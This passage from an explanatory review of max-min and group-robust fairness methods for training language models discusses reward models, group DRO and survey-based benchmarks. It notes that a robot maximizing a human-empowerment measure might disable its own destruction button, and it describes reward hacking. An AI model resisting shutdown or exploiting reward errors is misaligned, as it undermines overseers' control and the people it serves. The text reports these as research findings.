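This measure doesn't require the system to know anyone's actual goals, but it does require a model of the world that predicts how people with various goals would act, including their mistakes, habits and beliefs about one another. Someone also has to decide which goals to count. If the list splits every goal into two versions that the person can reach equally well, such as tea in a red cup and tea in a blue one, that person's power rises by exactly 1 bit. Unless the list is equally detailed for everyone, the measure therefore has an arbitrary constant, as the reward model does.

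Critics can also object that the measure ignores how much more people care about some goals than others. Someone who can do a thousand things, but not the one thing they want most, scores high. Heitzig and Potham accept this because they want to avoid guessing people's preferences, which they consider changeable and impossible to identify reliably. They also expect some unwelcome behavior. For example, a robot that maximizes this measure might disable a button for destroying it, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed the button.

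The 2025 paper includes a small experiment in a grid of cells, with one robot and one simulated human behind a locked door. The robot had no information about where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Because the experiment had only one human, it didn't test how the objective would divide power between people.

### The lowest of a hundred estimates

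Even with a perfect scale, the developer has to estimate each person's value, and max-min training relies on the lowest estimate. Suppose a hundred groups are equally well off, and each group's estimated value has a standard error of 0.2. The lowest of a hundred independent normal errors is on average 2.5 standard errors below zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_n \hat V_n\right] \approx V - 2.5 \times 0.2 = V - 0.5.$$

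Each time the developer repeats the measurement, a different group will appear to be half a unit worse off than it is. Training then helps whichever group scored low by chance in the latest sample.

Noise in the estimates can hide a real disadvantage. If the standard error is 0.2 and one group's true value is 0.3 below that of the 99 others, that group has the lowest estimate only about 18% of the time. With four times as many measurements, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the chance rises to about 68%. Noise distorts the lowest estimate more when there are more groups. In *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (2025), Eaton, Hussing and colleagues consider maximizing the reward of the worst-off among many overlapping demographic groups. With 1,024 equally well-off groups and a standard error of 0.2, the lowest estimate would be about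 0.65 below the true value.

Predictors have this problem too, but measuring them usually takes less work. A developer can test a new predictor on the same held-out examples as the old one. To estimate a policy's value for a group, the developer often has to run the policy from start to finish, and the results become outdated when the policy changes. If total reward has a standard deviation of 2 across runs, estimating a group's average with a standard error of 0.2 takes 100 runs. A hundred groups would need 10,000 runs each time the policy changes substantially.

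Softer objectives are less sensitive to noise in the value estimates. In the gradient of the α-fair objective, a person's weight is proportional to $V_n^{-\alpha}$. If everyone's true value is 2 and one person's estimate is 1.5 by chance, that person gets about 1.8 times the usual weight at $\alpha = 2$. If a developer trains only on the person with the lowest estimate, that person gets all the weight. Changing the weights gradually, as group DRO does, also averages out some of the noise, but the older measurements describe earlier versions of the policy.

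### Small groups and their reward models

If the rewards come from a reward model, the generalization gap appears before the policy is trained. A small group provides few comparisons, so the model of its preferences may fit those comparisons well but still be wrong about new answers. Li, Fang and colleagues also write in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* that labelers are often an uneven sample of the population, because some groups have less access or take part less.

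MaxMin-RLHF uses a separate reward model for each group. Mukherjee and colleagues apply a known bound to it, by which the error in a group's reward model is at most about

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

with probability $1 - \delta$. Here $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from the group, $d$ is now the number of features, and $C$ is a constant. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its bound is ten times as large as one for the whole dataset. When Mukherjee and colleagues varied the size of the minority in an experiment with film reviews, MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20% before the two groups' results came close to parity.

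Their remedy is to learn features shared by all the groups from everyone's comparisons, and to estimate only the mix of these features separately for each group. They derive a bound that depends on the total number of comparisons instead of $N_u$. That seems too optimistic for very small groups, because each group's mix still has to be estimated from its own comparisons. If a group supplied none, its mix could not be learned from other people's data, however much there was.

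### When the policy chooses its own data

In Ju and colleagues' setting, the agent observes rewards only for the actions it takes in the states it reaches. To find out how a driver would do in a distant suburb, the platform has to send a driver there.

An agent that underestimates an action may therefore never discover the mistake, even if the action would help the worst-off person. Ju and colleagues' favorable estimates counter this by making untried actions look attractive. But the agent is then experimenting on people, and under a max-min objective it will mostly try actions that might help whoever seems worst off. Where experiments are too risky or expensive and the agent must learn from a fixed dataset, they recommend assuming instead that rewards are at the unfavorable ends of their ranges. The agent then avoids actions it knows little about, including some that might have helped.

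The policy also determines which outputs the reward model scores. Training pushes the policy towards high-scoring outputs, including some that score highly only by mistake. Developers call this reward hacking. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a related problem, in which reward models fit their training set too closely and eventually stop reflecting what people prefer.

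Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained a language model to be both helpful and harmless. They checked the results with a separate evaluator not used in training. With untransformed rewards, the results got worse once training had moved the model far from its starting point. The transformed rewards did better at every distance, probably because they give little credit for raising an already high score, where the reward model can no longer distinguish good answers from slightly better ones. However, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports that leading defenses against reward hacking still struggle when outputs differ from those in the reward model's training data.

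Errors in the reward model are most dangerous for max-min training when the worst-off group is also small. Suppose a policy can choose among a hundred answers, all equally good for everyone. The reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the majority and, with a hundredth of the comparisons, 1.0 for the minority. The answer that scores highest for the majority will seem about 0.25 better than average, and the one that scores highest for the minority will seem about 2.5 better, although neither is actually better than the rest. The minority may then no longer appear worst off, and training will shift weight away from it.

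MaxMin-RLHF penalizes the policy for moving far from the original language model. This limits how much the policy can exploit such errors, but also how much it can change to help a group that the original model serves badly.

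## What happened when language models were trained for the worst-served group?

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer normally pools all the labelers' comparisons and trains one reward model on them. Since 2024, several teams have instead trained language models for whichever group the model serves worst. The models were small, and the groups were mostly simulated people, survey averages or sets of prompts.

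### One reward model for everyone

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with an argument against training a single reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons. Suppose 90% of the comparisons come from people who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ 80% of the time, and 10% come from people who prefer $a$ only 20% of the time. In the pooled data, $a$ wins 74% of the comparisons. The pooled reward model therefore scores $a$ about 1.0 higher than $b$, while one trained only on the minority's comparisons would score $a$ about 1.4 lower.

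Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this mismatch has a minimum size. If $\phi^*$ are the parameters of the pooled reward model and $\phi_u^*$ those of a model for group $u$ alone, then

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}.$$

Here $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback and $D$ bounds the size of the features. With two groups, $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between their preferences. The smaller and more unusual a group is, the worse the pooled model fits it. A second theorem turns this into a lower bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of one made for that group.

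They call this an impossibility result, but the standard they use is a policy that serves only one group. When groups want different things, any policy that gives everyone the same answers, including theirs, falls short of that standard for at least one group. Separate reward models don't remove the conflict, but they let the developer see it and choose a compromise.

If nobody has recorded who belongs to which group, the method infers the groups from the comparisons:

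1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each labeler to the reward model that gives that labeler's choices the highest probability.
3. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its own labelers, and return to step 2 until the assignments settle.

The algorithm then trains the policy over many rounds. In each round, it estimates the policy's value for every group with that group's reward model, picks the group with the lowest value, and improves the policy for that group's reward alone. It makes the improvement with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that limits how much the policy can change at once. Sagawa and colleagues had avoided training on only one group at a time because they considered it unstable.

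### Simulated majorities and minorities

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews. Four fifths of the comparisons favored the more positive review, as judged by a sentiment classifier, and the rest favored the shorter one. GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews without keeping them short when it was trained with a single reward model, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

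No people took part in this experiment, and the two preferences, for positive reviews and for short ones, hardly conflict, since a review can easily be both. The result resembles the one for the roadside sensors in federated learning.

The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 played the labelers, following instructions that described what each group liked. Chakraborty and colleagues first varied the mix of labelers behind a single reward model and measured how often it predicted each group's choices:

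| Larger to smaller group | Accuracy for the larger group | Accuracy for the smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a 2:1 imbalance, the reward model already did no better than chance for the smaller group. This is the basic failure of average-loss training, and it appeared at a milder imbalance than in many of the image datasets, probably because the two groups often wanted opposite things.

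They then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the original model on 50 prompts. These are the percentages of comparisons that each policy won, for the two groups in each of three pairs:

| | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, 1:1 | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| Pair 2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
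| Pair 3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

The large lead over the 10:1 models isn't a fair measure of the max-min objective, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned its reward models from 30 simulated people in each group, whereas the 10:1 models learned from imbalanced data. Compared with the 1:1 models, it raised the lower of the two win rates by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points, but a win rate on 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points. The increase in all three pairs is some evidence for the method, but balancing the data accounts for most of the improvement, as it did with group DRO on the image datasets.

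The experiment therefore doesn't test how max-min training works for a group that supplies little data, which Mukherjee and colleagues tested later.

After four rounds, the algorithm had put every simulated labeler in the right cluster. But each labeler followed one of two written instructions, so there were two clear clusters, and the developers had told the algorithm to look for two. Real people's tastes overlap, and clustering had worked much worse on the celebrity photographs.

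### Telling the model who is asking

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do without reward models. They build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. If people preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]\right).$$

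The bracket measures how much more strongly the policy $\pi$ favors the preferred answer over the rejected one than the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. At the start the two are the same, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the policy moves from the original.

Because this is an ordinary loss on labeled examples, group DRO carries over almost unchanged. The algorithm draws a comparison at random from the pooled data, so large groups come up more often. It corrects for this by dividing both the loss used to update the group's weight and the gradient by the group's share of the data. On average this is equivalent to drawing all groups equally often, but for a group with 1% of the data it multiplies the loss and gradient from each draw by 100, which makes the updates noisier.

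The larger difference from MaxMin-RLHF is that the prompt includes the group's name or a description of it, so the policy can give different groups different answers to the same question. Ramesh and colleagues prove that it makes no difference whether the developer applies the max-min rule when learning the reward or when optimizing the policy. Their proof relies on the best max-min policy being the same as the best ordinary one. The two are the same because the prompt identifies the group, so a flexible enough policy can do what is best for each group separately.

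In that ideal case, the group weights are useless. As with overparameterized predictors, they matter only if the policy has limited capacity or training is short. Ramesh and colleagues show that in the opposite case, where training changes only the last layer, the problem is convex in the parameters and has an equilibrium between policy and weights.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on survey data about opinions around the world. They report significantly better results for the worst-performing groups, smaller differences in loss between groups, and higher accuracy than methods without group weights. The survey answers come from real people, which is an improvement on simulated labelers, but multiple-choice answers to a pollster are a narrow sample of what people want from a language model. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the max-min objective may be too conservative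 and may lower average performance, and they explore a compromise between that objective and optimizing the average.

Group DRO needs group labels only in training, whereas this method also needs them whenever someone asks a question. A wrong label therefore does more damage, because as well as making a group's measured loss less accurate, it can result in a person getting an answer meant for a different group.

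### Countries as clients

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) treated each country as a group and as one client in federated learning. They used 2,554 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes, such as whether Germany has too much, too little or about the right amount of influence in the European Union.

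The language model receives the question and the options and has to predict what "a typical group" would answer. In one task it gives a probability for each option, and in the other it ranks the options. Its input doesn't include the country whose views will be used to judge the answer, so it can't adapt to each country as it can in the method of Ramesh and colleagues.

In each round of training, the server sends the questions and the model's answers to all the countries. Each country scores the answers with a small program called PluralLLM, which predicts how the country's respondents would answer a question from a few of their answers to other questions. The countries return only the scores to the server, which combines them into one reward and updates the model with PPO.

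Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, extended the study to three small models and added OpinionQA, a survey in which the clients are demographic groups in the United States, such as Protestants, Republicans and people with incomes over $100,000. They scored the answers in three main ways:

- For probabilities in the world survey, the score is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's distribution and the group's. The divergence is zero if the two are identical.
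- For probabilities in the American survey, where most answers form a scale, the score also depends on how far off the model is. If there are four options and it puts all its probability one step away from the right place, it scores 0.67.
- For rankings, the model gets credit for each option in exactly the right position, with more credit for higher positions. With four options, getting only the top one right earns 0.4.

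The simplest way to combine the groups' scores is to average them. The minimum rule uses the lowest score that any group gave to an answer. The third rule, called adaptive, shifts weight gradually towards groups with low scores in earlier rounds. It keeps a running average $h_g$ of each group's scores, 80% of which comes from the past and 20% from the current round, and computes the weights

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/0.1}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/0.1}}.$$

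A group whose running average is 0.1 lower than another's gets $e \approx 2.7$ times its weight. If $r_g$ is group $g$'s score for an answer and there are $N$ groups, the reward is

$$\log\left(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\right).$$

When the groups' scores are already almost equal, the rule switches to the plain average.

The weights and scores all lie between zero and one, and with many groups the products $\alpha_g r_g$ are small, so the formula is close to a weighted average of the scores, despite its logarithm and exponentials. The adaptive rule is therefore similar to group DRO, except that its weights depend mainly on recent scores rather than all past ones.

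### Which rule served the worst group best?

In the 2025 study, which used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the rules were hard to tell apart. When the reward was the distance between the model's probabilities and the group's, the average distance was 0.05 and that of the worst-served country 0.06, whether the server used the average, the minimum or the adaptive rule. In the ranking task, plain averaging gave the worst-served country the highest score, 0.47, against 0.45 for the adaptive rule and 0.44 for the minimum. (Their discussion credits the adaptive rule with a worst-country score of 0.61, but in their table that is the average over countries.)

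The differences were larger in 2026. Each cell of the next table gives the average score over all groups when the model predicted probabilities, followed by the score of the worst-served group.

| Survey and model | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Gemma 2B | 0.839 / 0.812 | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.861 / 0.843 |
| World, Llama 3B | 0.826 / 0.802 | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.848 / 0.834 |
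| World, Qwen 0.6B | 0.726 / 0.706 | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.824 / 0.809 |
| US, Gemma 2B | 0.860 / 0.823 | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.872 / 0.842 |
| US, Llama 3B | 0.859 / 0.824 | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.872 / 0.841 |

The adaptive rule was best on both measures in every row except Qwen on the American survey, where the minimum rule had the higher average, 0.823 against 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suspect that Qwen was too small to respond well to the adaptive weights.

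In three of the five rows, the minimum rule did slightly worse than averaging for the worst-served group, which it is meant to help. AFL also did slightly worse than q-FFL for the worst-served client.

The ranking task is where the adaptive rule made its largest gain. This table includes the model before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to give the most common answer across all groups:

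| Survey and model | Before | Average rule | Minimum rule | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, Gemma 2B | 0.339 / 0.329 | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| World, Llama 3B | 0.461 / 0.450 | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| World, Qwen 0.6B | 0.360 / 0.351 | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US, Gemma 2B | 0.471 / 0.318 | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
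| US, Llama 3B | 0.402 / 0.253 | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US, Qwen 0.6B | 0.366 / 0.239 | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

Gemma's score for its worst country on the world survey was 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with the adaptive rule, which is the gain of "up to 28%" that Srewa and colleagues highlight. But Gemma had scored 0.434 for its worst country before they trained it on the survey. Most of the 28% therefore makes up for harm done by the earlier training, and the improvement over the original model is about 6%.

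On the American survey, the adaptive rule never gave the worst group the highest score. The minimum rule did so for Llama, and the model before reinforcement learning, which had learned only the majority's answers, did so for Gemma and Qwen. Most of these differences are tiny and the tables don't give the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence that one method is better than another. But the results do show that the gains on the world survey don't carry over to every set of groups.

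Training for the average hurt the worst-off group most clearly with Llama on the world survey. Reinforcement learning with the average rule raised the average score from 0.461 to 0.526 but lowered the worst country's score from 0.450 to 0.417.

### The minimum of what?

The minimum rule's poor results are weaker evidence against max-min training than they seem. The rule takes the minimum separately for each question, while the tables average each group's scores over all the questions and report the lowest average. These are different objectives because the expected minimum differs from the lowest expectation.

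Suppose there are two groups and two questions. One model scores 1.0 for group A and 0.4 for group B on the first question, and the reverse on the second, so each group averages 0.7. Another model scores 0.6 for both groups on both questions. The minimum rule ranks the second model higher because its lowest score on each question is 0.6 instead of 0.4, but the tables would rank the first model higher. The rule does not account for the fact that neither group is worse off on both questions under the first model.

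A fairer test would give priority to the group with the lowest average, as MaxMin-RLHF does. The adaptive rule comes closer to this than the minimum rule, because its weights depend on averages over many questions. It may succeed just because it uses the right quantity and changes its weights slowly, so its success is not an argument against putting the worst-off group first.

A more serious problem is that the scores measure how well the language model agrees with PluralLLM's predictions about a country, which may not match the country's actual views. PluralLLM supplies the reward in training, and its predictions are also the target in the test. Srewa and colleagues held out a fifth of the questions, so the test does check whether the language model can handle new questions. But if PluralLLM misjudges a country with few answers on file, the language model learns the error and scores well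 for repeating it. Such errors would be most likely in the small groups that worst-group training should protect.

Srewa and colleagues made this choice because each country answered only some of the questions, and the predictor fills the gaps. They could still have computed a separate score on the questions each country did answer. The difference between the two scores would have directly measured the generalization gap.

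Using countries as clients also doesn't solve the problem of coarse groups. If 95% of a country's respondents give one answer and 5% another, a model that reports exactly these shares gets a perfect score. The model describes the country well, but the score doesn't measure how well it serves the 5%. All the clients in the test had also taken part in training. Srewa and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that the survey may make it relatively easy to please all groups at once, so topics with sharper conflicts would be a harder test.

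### Math problems in place of people

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* is the most direct application of group DRO to reinforcement learning in language models, but its groups are sets of math problems. The algorithm tracks how often at least one of eight attempts at each problem succeeds, and sorts the problems into ten bins by this rate. A problem moves to another bin as the model gets better at it.

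The underlying training method samples four attempts per problem and rewards each one according to how much better it was than the average of the four. The group DRO version keeps a running average of the loss in each bin, turns these averages into weights with an exponential function, and multiplies the updates from each problem by its bin's weight. In an idealized form, this minimizes

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B} e^{\eta L_b},$$

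where $L_b$ is the loss in bin $b$ and $B$ is the number of bins. The result always lies between the largest $L_b$ and that value plus $\log(B)/\eta$. With ten bins and $\eta = 10$, it exceeds the worst bin's loss by at most 0.23.

A second version leaves the weights unchanged and varies the number of attempts per problem. If one bin's updates have four times the variance of another's, the best use of a fixed budget is to give each problem in the first bin twice as many attempts. The algorithm approximates this rule while keeping an average of four attempts per problem.

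Tencent researchers tested the two versions separately on three Qwen3 models. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of eight attempts was correct, using the best checkpoint from each run:

| Model size | Ordinary training | Weighted bins | Reallocated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

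In a smaller study on a collection of competition problems, accuracy on the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training and 37.7% with a version of group DRO that put most of its weight on about 12 groups. Smoothing the losses over time spread the weight over about 24 groups and raised the worst group's accuracy to 39.6%.

Exponential weights that change gradually can work in reinforcement learning, even though the groups shift as the policy improves, and the smoothing seems to help. It adds a moderate amount of computation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, one stage of each training step took 0.36 seconds instead of 0.04.

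These results aren't evidence about fairness, and not only because the groups aren't people. If all four attempts at a problem fail, none of them is better than the average, and the problem contributes almost nothing to training. The loss that determines the weights therefore doesn't measure how often the model fails. In the experiments, most of the weight often went to problems the models could already solve some of the time, not to those they never solved. This makes sense for teaching mathematics because it focuses training on what the model can learn next. Applied to people, the same weighting would favor those the model can most easily help next, and someone for whom every attempt failed would get no help.

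This is almost the reverse of the failure in supervised learning where a group that is hard to serve gets all the weight. The experiments avoided that failure by using a signal that fades when a problem is too hard, rather than by estimating what is attainable. The rewards also only checked whether an answer was correct. A developer who trains for people would have to rely on reward models, whose errors and arbitrary scales were not a factor in these experiments.

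### Mixing finished policies

Max-min training with reward models is expensive. The developer has to train a reward model for each group and then run reinforcement learning against all of them, and Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, add that competing objectives make this training unstable. They propose training one policy for each objective in the ordinary way and mixing the finished policies:

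$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \prod_k \pi_k(y|x)^{\lambda_k}.$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ add up to one, and finding them requires no further training of the language models.

Multiplying probabilities favors answers that are reasonably likely under every policy. Suppose one policy chooses answers $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probabilities of 70%, 5% and 25%, and another with 5%, 70% and 25%. With equal weights, the mixture chooses them with probabilities of about 30%, 30% and 40%. The compromise $c$ becomes the most likely answer, although it was only the second most likely under each policy.

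Before mixing, the method has to put the objectives on a common scale. Otherwise, max-min training would follow one reward alone if an arbitrary constant made it the lowest for every answer. Wang and colleagues subtract from each reward $r_k$ the amount

$$\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r_k(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

This subtraction removes any constant. The subtracted amount is the highest value that any policy could reach for that objective, after the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. Maximizing the smallest normalized value is therefore the same as minimizing the largest regret, so it doesn't always favor the objective with the worst result.

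In the main experiment, the objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, not the preferences of different people. GPT models compared the answers with those of the original model, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters. These are the lowest of the three win rates for each method, with a weak and a strong penalty for moving away from the original:

| | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
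| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |
| Averaging the three policies' parameters | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF had the lowest minimum in both columns, although it is the only one of the three methods that uses reinforcement learning to raise the minimum. With the weak penalty, all three methods made the model less helpful than before training, possibly because the weak penalty let errors in the rewards do more damage.

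The methods differed in what they learned from as well as in their objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. MaxMin-RLHF used three publicly available reward models, while the other two methods started from policies trained directly on comparisons. Its policy may have scored well with those reward models and still lost according to the GPT judges. That would be the same gap between training and use that hurts small groups in supervised learning, but unstable training or badly matched scales could also explain the loss. Wang and colleagues also assume that the developer knows which preference each labeler holds, and leave unknown preferences to later work.
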